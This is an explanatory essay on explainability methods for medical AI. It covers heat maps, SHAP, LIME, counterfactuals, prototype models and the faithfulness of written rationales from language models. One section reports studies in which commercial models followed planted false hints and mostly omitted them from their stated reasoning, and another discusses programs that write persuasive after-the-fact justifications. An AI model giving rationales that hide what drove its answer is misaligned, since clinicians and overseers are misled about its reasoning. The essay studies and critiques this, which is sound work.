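The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how fast the melanoma score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter and the others stayed the same. This gradient is the derivative ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, where *S* is the score and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*. For example, if increasing a pixel's brightness by 0.01 would raise the score from 0.930 to 0.932, the gradient is 0.2. The program then gives the largest values the strongest colours.

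A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to the image. When a score is already close to 1, such changes may hardly move it, so even the pixels that produced the score can have gradients near zero. Integrated Gradients, a refinement, starts from a baseline such as a black image, turns it step by step into the patient's photograph, and adds up the gradients along the way. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the photograph.

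Grad-CAM makes a coarse heat map from the gradients in one of the network's last layers, where each value summarises a whole region of the image. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, a study of chest X-ray classifiers, describes how the program then enlarges this map to the size of the X-ray and lays it on top.

All these methods need access to the network's internal settings, so the buyer of a closed product gets one of these maps only if the manufacturer supplies it.

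### Two findings, three explanations

LIME and SHAP, the best-known methods for scoring features, require only that the system can be run on altered inputs. In an invented example, a program predicts a patient's risk of infection from two findings, fever and a raised white cell count, and the patient has both. The program predicts 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with fever alone, 0.20 with a raised white cell count alone and 0.70 with both.

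SHAP uses Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP adds the findings one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one contributes.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| B first, then A | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Fever receives a score of 0.35 and the white cell count 0.25. The scores add up to the 0.60 difference between this patient's risk and the risk with neither finding.

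LIME imitates the system in the neighbourhood of one case. It alters the patient's data in many ways, runs the system on each version and fits a simple formula to the results, with more weight on the versions closest to the original. In a simplified version for this patient, the case with both findings has a weight of 1, each case with one finding a weight of ½ and the case with neither a weight of ¼. The best-fitting formula is then

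risk ≈ −0.03 + 0.40 × A + 0.30 × B,

where A and B are 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The formula gives this patient a risk of 0.67 instead of 0.70, which is close. For a patient with neither finding it gives a negative risk, which is impossible.

A third approach is to remove one finding at a time. Removing fever lowers the risk by 0.50, and removing the raised count lowers it by 0.40. These scores add up to 0.90, more than the patient's entire risk.

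So fever scores 0.35, 0.40 or 0.50, even though we know all four of the program's possible outputs. All three scores are correct, because each measures something different. But none of them shows that the two findings together raise the risk by 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects, which a doctor would want to know.

Ten features can be added in more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP has to estimate the average from a sample. Most programs also cannot run with a feature missing. SHAP fills the gap with values from other patients, so the scores depend on who those patients are.

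### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

A heat map can look convincing without depending on the network it is supposed to explain. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this by replacing a trained network's settings with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change as a result.

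Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps as before. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been randomized. The values that distinguish evidence for the output from evidence against it were by then unrelated to the original ones, but someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change.

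In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks matched the shuffled labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted plausible-looking parts of the image. The researchers compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

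These results are the source of the common claim that heat maps look reassuring even for untrained systems. The claim is true of some methods, but plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network, and such a map can still misrepresent what the network used.

### Comparison with radiologists' markings

Another test compares the highlighted area with the area a doctor would mark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes an October 2022 study by Adriel Saporta and colleagues that did this for seven heat-map methods and ten conditions commonly diagnosed on chest X-rays. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the disease. The researchers concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual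 clinical decisions.

Maps do better on some tasks. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 CT images. The hottest point of the map fell on the lesion in 91% of cases. On average, the area shared by the map and the outline was 72% of the total area they covered. Three radiologists were also more accurate with the maps (99.9%) than without them (96.7%), but they read each scan without the map first, so some of the gain may come from looking twice.

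Comparing a heat map with a radiologist's outline measures how well the two agree, not how faithfully the map shows what the network used. If a network detects a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a faithful map should highlight the drain, and it would score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed lung. An unfaithful map could score well because it favours the kind of structure that doctors outline. A poor match may come from a flaw in the map or in the system, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

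One way to remove this ambiguity is to build the explanation into the system. *MedicalPatchNet* presents a chest X-ray classifier that scores each patch of the image and uses those scores to reach its output. Its average AUC on the ten conditions was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network, so this more transparent design performed almost as well. The clinician still has to work out what in a high-scoring patch raised the score.

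### Cues that nobody suspects

Heat maps could be especially useful for exposing a system that relies on something medically irrelevant. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built such systems on purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one experiment, they trained networks to estimate the stage of a child's bone development from hand X-rays. They added a hospital tag to every training image from the pre-puberty group, and the networks learned to use the tag as a cue. In other experiments, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue to other images switched the output to the associated group more than 85% of the time.

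The researchers then compared heat maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag, using a similarity scale where 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. For images with the tag, the defective network's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, so someone who suspected the tag could have confirmed the suspicion. But maps from a sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so heat maps highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

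Guided Backprop, which had failed the earlier checks with random settings, scored highest in both comparisons. A method that tends to highlight sharp edges in any image will find a sharp-edged tag, but that is weak evidence about the network.

All the methods struggled with the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. The study also mentions a hip-fracture system that relied on which scanner had taken the image. A heat map has no obvious place to mark such a cue, because the scanner affects the whole image.

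If the tag is absent from the image, a user has to notice something odd about the map without knowing what to look for. The researchers concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal an unknown cue in this way. Their similarity scores leave some room for doubt, because for three of the four methods, the maps from defective and sound networks were only weakly similar (0.35 to 0.39 on the hand X-rays). But a clinician has no sound version of her system to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

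Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without a warning about irrelevant cues, the median rating for a defective classifier was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a heat map. When participants were warned, the median with a heat map was still 3. The median fell to 2 only for participants who saw a concept-based explanation, which measures how strongly the output depends on a feature someone named in advance. The heat maps made people a little more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the defective classifier.

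### What a feature score cannot settle

A doctor who reads that the white cell count contributed +0.25 to the predicted risk will probably infer that a higher count would raise that risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference may be no more reliable than a guess.

The proof covers methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the system's output for the patient and its average output over a baseline group. A method is linear if, whenever the system adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

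A program with only one feature illustrates the problem. It predicts a risk of 0.30 from a patient's blood value and an average risk of 0.10 for the baseline group. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 0.20, the full difference, because there are no other features. Two such programs could both give this score even if the predicted risk keeps rising beyond this patient's value in one but has already peaked and is falling in the other. The doctor therefore cannot tell from the score whether a higher blood value would raise or lower the predicted risk.

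Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this. For any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the patient's value, they construct two systems that respond in those two ways and receive the same score. Any rule for inferring the response from the score then has, in the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

which a coin flip also achieves. The theorem requires a type of system flexible enough to include both constructed examples, as neural networks of reasonable size are. It does not apply to linear formulas, which most methods explain correctly.

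A zero score is no safer to interpret. The researchers cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an entry criterion did not affect the survival result. The theorem shows that the scores alone cannot support that conclusion, though it does not prove the conclusion false.

Worst cases may be rare in practice, so the researchers also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets, none of them made up of patient cases. They checked whether the scores showed which direction a feature moved the output, and whether the feature had much influence at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. The image tests scored single pixels, which is a harsher test than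 scoring whole regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that scores for single features can fail even for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and proposes scoring groups of features together.

A more direct way to test whether a feature matters is to change it and run the system again. A clinician could test whether the white cell count matters by entering a different count and reading the new output, if the product allows it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether a system responds to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, assuming a limit on how abruptly the output can change. By their formula, five runs are enough for a single feature.

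### Ink around a mole

Surgical skin markings are a real example of an irrelevant cue that can affect skin-cancer systems. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) studied the effect of gentian violet, the purple ink doctors use to mark skin before an operation. They tested a neural network approved for medical use in Europe on three sets of images, each showing 130 lesions. Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) quotes Winkler as saying that the markings raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles and therefore the rate of false positives.

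A heat map that highlighted the ink would help here. The dermatologist knows that ink does not cause melanoma, so she would have good reason to set the output aside. She could also wipe the skin, take another photograph and see whether the output changed.

The ink does carry some information, however. Doctors mostly mark lesions they intend to remove, so a marked lesion at a skin clinic may well be more likely to be malignant. In the terms used earlier, the ink is higher-order evidence, since it indicates that some doctor was worried. If the dermatologist drew the marks herself and the system then returns "melanoma", the output may partly reflect her own suspicion, so it isn't a fully independent second opinion.

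### Tissue far from the tumour

Herrmann and colleagues consider a case where the meaning of the highlighted area is less obvious. A system reports a tumour, but its heat map marks tissue far from the suspicious area. The doctor could dismiss this as a strange error, like mistaking a dragonfly for a manhole cover. But they point out that such systems can combine information from all over an image and might find connections that no doctor knows about. Severe chronic diseases affect the whole body, so distant tissue could carry a real sign of disease. Because the map shows which data mattered but not why, the doctor cannot tell whether the system made a strange error or found an unknown correlation.

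A colleague who believed in such a connection could say so and defend it. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that even retrieving similar past cases would help, because a pattern that the cases share might still be a coincidence. The cause may also be invisible, in which case the doctor finds nothing in the highlighted tissue and still has only the system's past performance to go on.

The experiments with hospital tags raise a third possibility, that the map is wrong and the network did not use the distant tissue at all. A doctor can sometimes rule this out by covering that part of the image and running the system again. If the output changes from "tumour" to "no tumour", the covered area probably mattered, although the cover itself may have caused the change.

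Testing whether the connection is real is harder, but it does not require a causal explanation. A hospital could cover the distant tissue in many past images and measure how much accuracy falls. If accuracy also falls on images from several other hospitals, the tissue probably contains useful information about the disease. If it falls only at the hospital that supplied the training data, the system has more likely learned a local habit, such as where technicians place a label. Herrmann and colleagues are right that this is research, which a doctor cannot do while her patient waits.

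But they conclude too quickly that the doctor has only the system's general record to go on. If a hospital stored the heat maps, it could count how often outputs with distant highlights turned out to be right. In an invented example, a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. The map marks distant tissue in 100 of them, and the system is right in only 70 of those (70%), compared with 880 of the other 900 (98%). The heat map would then work like the monitors described earlier, and a distant highlight would be a reason to trust the output less. The doctor could use this warning without knowing why the system had used that tissue, which the map would not explain.

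### The dispute over approximate explanations

Critics conclude from such problems that post-hoc explanations do little for clinicians. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes this conclusion but sets out the criticism fully. Boris Babic and colleagues called these explanations "fool's gold" in 2021 because they rationalise an output and give doctors only a semblance of understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the model unnecessary. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that explaining how a system reached an output does not justify accepting it.

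Rudin's argument applies to complete explanations, but a partial one can be exactly right. "Without the fever, this patient's predicted risk would be 0.20" is true of the invented infection program and much shorter than a list of everything the program does. A gradient is computed from the network's own settings, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly identifies the effect of sufficiently small changes. So when a post-hoc explanation matches the system, the match is not mere chance, contrary to the critics in Hatherley and colleagues' account. The critics have much better support for the narrower claim that a clinician cannot assume a map or score is faithful just because it looks sensible.

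Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximate explanations can help even if they do not reproduce the system's reasoning. Their best evidence is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the system's output alone. The radiologists with heat maps more often followed correct outputs and overruled wrong ones. This result shows that heat maps can help, but other experiments found no benefit or even harm, so it does not show that they help in general.

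This gain is possible even if the critics are right about faithfulness. A heat map can draw a radiologist's attention to a faint shadow she had overlooked. Once she has seen the shadow, she has direct evidence of her own, and it no longer matters whether the network used the shadow or something next to it.

Hatherley and colleagues also claim that post-hoc explanations improve "functional understanding", roughly the ability to predict how the output would change with the input. They cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations improved this ability. But in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, SHAP and Integrated Gradients failed to reveal how the output would change. Both results can be right, since some methods did work on simpler data. Together, they mean that a manufacturer who promises such understanding should have to demonstrate it for the particular product and method.

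The third claim, that explanations help clinicians justify their decisions, has the least support. Hatherley and colleagues want to combine a post-hoc explanation with information about the system's design, training data, reliability and known weaknesses. They do not argue that the explanation justifies the output itself. The information about the system would be just as valuable without the heat map.

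They also ask why machines should meet a higher standard than human experts, whose explanations often do not match how they reached their judgments. But when a colleague points out an irregular border, the dermatologist can at least check that claim. A red patch over the same border on a heat map gives the dermatologist no specific claim to check, because it could refer to the border, the colour, a hair or the edge of a ruler.

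Ghassemi and colleagues' version of this objection is that explanations can help people study a system in general but not judge a single case. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that this applies mostly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. An entry in a patient's record, such as body mass index or blood glucose, has a clear meaning, so a clinician can consider whether it should have affected the output.

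A feature score can help a doctor if she treats it as a suggestion and tests it. Suppose the infection program gives a high score to the white cell count, and the doctor knows that her patient takes steroids, which can raise the count without infection. She then has a specific reason to doubt the output, and she can enter a normal count to see how far the predicted risk falls. In this invented example, the risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.30.

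## Can similar cases, counterfactuals or written rationales give reasons a clinician can check?

A heat map shows the dermatologist only where to look, but some other explanations also tell her what to look for. A program can show her past patients it treats as similar, alter the photograph until the output changes, report intermediate findings such as the shape of a border, or produce a written rationale. Any of these might lead her to something on the heel that she can confirm by looking.

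### Past patients whom the system treats as alike

To retrieve similar cases, a program converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers like those the Stanford group used to look for missed bleeds. It then returns the past images whose lists are closest to the new patient's. Suppose the dermatologist receives ten earlier lesions, and laboratory tests showed that eight were melanomas. Those results hold even if the system is wrong about the heel. She relies on the system only to choose comparable lesions, and she can check its choice by looking at the photographs. She has a reason to re-examine her diagnosis if they show the same pattern of pigment, and to distrust the output if all they share with her photograph is a ruler at the edge.

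Herrmann and colleagues discuss a heat map that marks tissue far from a suspected tumour. They doubt that similar cases would help, because those cases might share a change by chance. They add that even a real correlation would not give the doctor causal knowledge.

Requiring causal knowledge seems too demanding, because doctors rely on many signs they cannot fully explain. The worry about chance is more serious, and retrieval makes it worse because the program picks cases that resemble the patient's image. These cases will tend to share features whether or not those features have anything to do with tumours. The doctor also needs to see similar patients without a tumour. If eight of ten retrieved tumour cases show the distant change, but so do seven of ten tumour-free cases, the change is nearly worthless as a sign. A product could show the closest cases for each diagnosis side by side,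 though ten of each would reveal only large differences.

### Changing the image until the output flips

Counterfactual explanations show how the output would change if the patient's data were different. For example, a doctor might enter a normal white cell count into the infection program and see the predicted risk fall.

Counterfactuals are harder to make for photographs, because a lesion's border can't be changed by typing in a new value. Changes too small to see may also flip the output, as they did when a model labelled a panda as a gibbon, and a dermatologist would learn nothing from these. A useful counterfactual has to be a realistic photograph that differs from the original in ways the dermatologist can see.

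Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington produced such photographs to audit five skin-cancer classifiers, including commercial ones. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) describes three steps:

1. Each classifier labelled images of skin lesions as likely malignant or likely benign.
2. For each classifier, the researchers trained a second program to generate thousands of altered images that looked "more benign" or "more malignant" to that classifier.
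3. Two dermatologists examined the images to work out which features had influenced the classifier. Images that had crossed from benign to malignant were especially informative.

Dermatologists use many of the features themselves, such as irregular dark pigmentation and the blue-white veil (a bluish area beneath a whitish glaze). But some classifiers also responded to medically doubtful features, such as the amount of hair on the surrounding skin. Roxana Daneshjou, the study's senior author, suggests that a training set may have happened to contain many melanomas on hairy skin.

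The dermatologists in this audit named the feature that mattered, which a heat map does not do. Their interpretation could still be wrong. If the generating program darkens the pigment and thickens the hair in the same image, the result does not show which change flipped the output. Grote notes that counterfactual explanations have reliability problems similar to those of heat maps.

The audit also examined classifiers rather than individual patients. A dermatologist who knows that her classifier responds to hair can trim the hair around a mole and photograph it again, but she has learned nothing about the mole. A counterfactual made from her patient's photograph would be more useful. If the output changes to "benign" when the program removes a blue-white veil from the image, she can check whether the lesion really has one.

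### Prototypes and named findings

Developers can also build the explanation into the system. A concept-based model first estimates named findings, such as the shape of a tumour's margin, then calculates the diagnosis from them. A prototype-based model compares parts of the image with typical examples learned in training.

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote examines a prototype-based model that Alina Barnett and colleagues published in 2021. The model classifies masses on mammograms as benign or malignant. Expert radiologists marked the margins of masses on some of the training images, and the training procedure penalised the model for using irrelevant parts of the picture. Given a new mammogram, the model highlights a region, compares it with prototypical margins and uses the comparison to estimate the probability of cancer. A radiologist can check whether the highlighted margin resembles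 the prototype.

The radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.91, and the model was about seven points lower. Grote considers such designs the most promising response to opacity, but he notes that this study did not establish how much accuracy the design loses compared with an unconstrained network, or whether it reduces doctors' diagnostic errors. He also asks, fairly, whether a map built into the network's last layers is any more faithful than one added afterwards. The earlier layers still turn the mammogram into numbers in a way that nobody can follow, so the model may rate a margin as close to a spiky prototype because of something no radiologist would recognise as spikiness.

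Grote expects the approach to work best where doctors already understand the diagnostic criteria well. A model limited to the margins of masses could not discover the unknown correlation in distant tissue that Herrmann and colleagues imagine. But it gives the radiologist an intermediate claim, such as "spiky margin", that she can check against the mammogram without knowing how the model arrived at it.

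### Does a written rationale report what drove the answer?

A language model comes closest of these systems to the colleague who points to an irregular border, because it can give reasons in sentences. But it generates those sentences the same way as the answer, one fragment at a time. Each new fragment depends on the text so far, so the reasons can influence the answer only if they come first, and even then nothing guarantees that they do. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that simply asking a model to explain itself does not ensure a faithful explanation.

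Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested three leading commercial models of 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that many of the stated steps had not determined the answer.

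Overlap between the reasons could also explain this result. One of the questions describes a baby with repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and large bubbles inside his white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. A doctor who cited all four findings would probably give the same diagnosis without the silver hair, but her stated reasons would still be honest. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

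They also report that removing a step corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made right answers wrong. But the models answered only 8 to 14 questions wrongly, so the correction rate depends on very few cases. Across all questions, accuracy fell slightly when steps were missing.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Removing a concept the model had cited changed its answer 23% of the time overall, 21% of the time when the answer was correct and 40% when it was incorrect. Bolla and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

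The difference could also arise without any shortcuts. Questions that models answer correctly tend to be easier, and an easy question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it. An unsure model may change its answer after any alteration, and the test counts every such change as proof that the missing concept mattered. In the researchers' worked example, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, one model also changed its answer when they only reworded the question.

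Afolabi and colleagues' experiment with hints is more convincing because the researchers controlled what changed the answer. They added to each question a false statement that a particular option was correct.

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
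| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

The researchers searched the explanations for phrases that refer to the hint, so they may have missed subtle mentions. Even so, most of the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini left out a hint that had clearly affected the answer. But the models showed almost no tendency to choose option B after seeing three sample questions whose correct answer was always B, so not every irrelevant cue affects their answers.

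Afolabi and colleagues tested only explicit hints, but a referral letter that names a suspected diagnosis might have a similar effect. If the dermatologist writes "suspected melanoma" in her request, the model may repeat her suspicion and add reasons for it.

Tests from 2025 gave similar results. Afolabi and colleagues describe MedOmni-45°, a set of medical questions with seven kinds of hint. They report that no model was highly accurate while also resisting misleading hints and acknowledging them. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found after-the-fact rationalisation even on realistic questions with no planted cue, at rates that varied widely between models.

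*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes a more direct test, which edits the rationale itself, for models that answer questions about medical images. The researchers change a clinically meaningful detail in the model's reasoning, give the edited text back to the model and check whether the answer changes to match. For example, if they replace "irregular border" with "smooth border" and the model still answers "melanoma", the answer probably didn't depend on the border. They also attribute the same edited text to the model, a senior radiologist or a medical student, to see whether the supposed source makes a difference.

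### Are the findings and citations real?

A rationale can be wrong about the patient as well as about the model. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which Huppertz and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, 206 radiographs and other scans. It reported findings that were not in the image 258 times in 412 responses. Its first diagnosis was correct for 8% of the images without clinical context and 29% with it, so much of its limited success depended on the accompanying text. Newer models may invent far fewer findings, but a radiologist who reads that there is "a small effusion on the left" still has to look for the fluid before she can count the statement as evidence.

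Some systems also cite medical guidelines. Zohny's *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?* discusses AMIE, a Google system with one program that talks to patients and another that plans their care. For a patient with a suspected adrenal tumour, AMIE cited a guideline from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England, and a document from BMJ Best Practice. In a study with simulated patients, reviewers judged that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations agreed with guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians.

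Zohny accepts that AMIE may generate some of its stated reasoning after the fact. He suggests that the citations may deserve more weight than the reasoning, because a clinician can verify them. This seems right, but the percentages above measure whether the recommendations matched guidelines, not how often a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. A model might recommend the right test and cite a document that never mentions it.

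To check a citation, the clinician has to find out whether the document exists, supports the claim and applies to her patient. The last step is easy to overlook. A guideline can establish that a certain pattern of pigment calls for a biopsy, but it only becomes useful once she has seen that pattern on her patient's heel herself.

### A faithful reason and a checkable one

A reason is checkable if the clinician can confirm or refute it without trusting the system. A faithful reason, meaning one that describes what actually led to the output, may not be checkable. For example, an engineer might correctly explain that an output depended on a particular number deep inside a network, but a dermatologist could not check that. A language model might also choose "melanoma" because of a hint and then cite an irregular border, which the dermatologist can confirm is there even though it did not lead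 to the answer.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that checklists for grading a rationale verify what it states, not why the model states it. Finding out why takes an experiment, such as removing a hint from the prompt and asking again. A clinician has little time for this during a consultation, but if the rationale mentions a lesion's irregular border, she can look at the border herself. If she sees that it is irregular, she has evidence about the lesion itself, regardless of why the model mentioned it.

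Suppose the system returns "melanoma" for the spot on the heel with one of two rationales:

- "The appearance of the lesion is highly suggestive of melanoma, and its features are consistent with malignancy."
- "The pigment follows the ridges of the skin, not the furrows between them."

The first rationale only restates the diagnosis. The dermatologist has nothing to look for, so she has only the output and its record, and the probability of melanoma in the invented test stays at 73%. The second rationale makes a claim about the heel that she can check. On the soles of the feet, pigment along the ridges is a recognised warning sign of melanoma, while pigment in the furrows is typical of harmless moles. She can see which pattern is present with a magnifying instrument.

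Her conclusion should then depend partly on whether the rationale was faithful. Suppose pigment along the ridges is 24 times as common in melanomas as in benign lesions, and pigment in the furrows is ten times as common in benign lesions as in melanomas. The prior odds are again 1 to 9, and the output "melanoma" by itself multiplies them by 24.

| What she sees on the heel | The system used this feature | The system used something unrelated |
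|---|---|---|
| Pigment along the ridges | 73% | 98% |
| Pigment in the furrows | 1% | 21% |

In the top left cell, the system returned "melanoma" because it detected the ridge pattern, so the output and her observation are the same piece of evidence and she should count it only once. In the top right cell, she has two separate pieces of evidence and can multiply the odds by 24 for each. A confirmed finding therefore raises the probability more if the output was not based on it.

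The bottom row, where the stated reason is wrong, matters more in practice. If the system returned "melanoma" because it mistook furrows for ridges, she has found its error and can disregard the output. If the rationale is unfaithful and the system used something unrelated, the output is still evidence and the chance of melanoma remains 21%. Since she usually can't tell whether the system used the reason it gave, she shouldn't dismiss the output just because that reason was wrong.

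Faithfulness also matters for later patients. A colleague who gives ridges as his reason will probably look for ridges next time, so the clinician learns something about when to rely on him. If a rationale had no influence on the AI's output, it is a poor guide to the AI's later outputs.

Even a true and relevant finding can accompany a wrong diagnosis. Dried blood under the skin of the heel can also follow the ridges, so the dermatologist would still want to pare the surface with a blade. The rationale did not mention this possibility. It gives only a selection of reasons, so every reason she checks may be true while the most important fact is missing.

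### A second program that writes the justification

If a reason can be useful without being faithful to how a diagnosis was reached, a black box could make the diagnosis and another program could supply the reasons. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022), in *Three observations about justifying AI*, discuss such a design and call it "justifying AI". The second program receives the output of an accurate black box and writes a medical justification for it. Muralidharan and colleagues compare this with an existing program that justifies identifying a bird as a Western grebe by citing its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eyes. The justification is detailed enough to rule out a similar bird, the Laysan albatross.

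The second program does not have to reveal how the first one works. In their view, physicians need to be able to give good reasons for their decisions, which does not require knowing an algorithm's inner workings. They also expect the justifications to help doctors notice errors, because a competent doctor should recognise a bad medical justification, and that would be a sign that the black box has made an error.

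Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The asthma patients in its data had done better, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A doctor who read "lower risk because of asthma" would know something was wrong.

But a program whose task is to write good medical justifications might leave out the asthma and cite the patient's young age and normal blood pressure instead. Both might be true, which would make the output look well supported. A clinician could detect the error from the justification only if it reported what the black box used, or if the second program failed to find good reasons for the wrong output. A more fluent program fails less often, so it gives fewer warnings. Afolabi and colleagues similarly warn that a persuasive rationale can accompany an incorrect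 answer.

Suppose a black box is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and the second program writes a convincing justification for 90% of the correct outputs and 20% of the wrong ones. Doctors then see 865 convincing justifications, 10 of them (about 1%) for wrong outputs, and 135 unconvincing ones, 40 of them (30%) for wrong outputs. If a more persuasive program also wrote convincing justifications for 90% of the wrong outputs, the error rate would be 5% whether or not the justification was convincing, the same as with no justification.

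These figures also depend on doctors agreeing about what is convincing. In another part of Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians rated the models' answers to 30 patients' questions for accuracy, logical consistency and other qualities, and agreed only moderately with one another.

Muralidharan and colleagues also acknowledge that, because medical knowledge has gaps, some correct outputs will have no plausible justification yet. Doctors prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although nobody fully understands why it works. A doctor who rejected every output that lacked a good justification would therefore sometimes reject the best available advice.

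A hospital could reduce the risk of one-sided justifications by having the second program write a justification for each diagnosis. Herrmann and colleagues observe that heat maps offer nothing like a differential diagnosis, in which a doctor compares competing explanations of the same symptoms and eliminates the weaker ones. Two opposing justifications would provide some of the material for that comparison. If the justification for "benign" reads as well as the one for "melanoma", the dermatologist knows not to rely on the quality of the writing, and she can check which of the findings in both lists are on the heel.

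## Do explanations and confidence information improve clinicians' decisions?

A clinician relies on a system appropriately if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A heat map, citation or confidence score should help her tell whether an output is right. It may instead make her more likely to follow any output, right or wrong, and her average accuracy can still go up.

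In an invented trial, clinicians see a system's outputs either alone or with an explanation that they find convincing.

| | Output alone | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy when the output is right | 90% | 97% |
| Clinicians' accuracy when the output is wrong | 60% | 20% |
| Average if 90% of outputs are right | 87% | 89% |
| Average if 80% of outputs are right | 84% | 82% |

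The explanation makes clinicians miss twice as many of the system's errors. Their average accuracy still rises if nine outputs in ten are right, but falls if only eight in ten are. Researchers choose how many wrong outputs to include in a trial, so they can make the same explanation look helpful or harmful even if clinicians respond to it in the same way. To avoid this, they have to report results separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

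Some trials cannot show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its study included only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a trial, an explanation that led people to accept all advice would produce the best results.

### Heat maps on a biased system

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states to see AI outputs with or without heat maps. The participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Six of the cases came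 with AI outputs, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately included model that was systematically biased.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Output alone | Output with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

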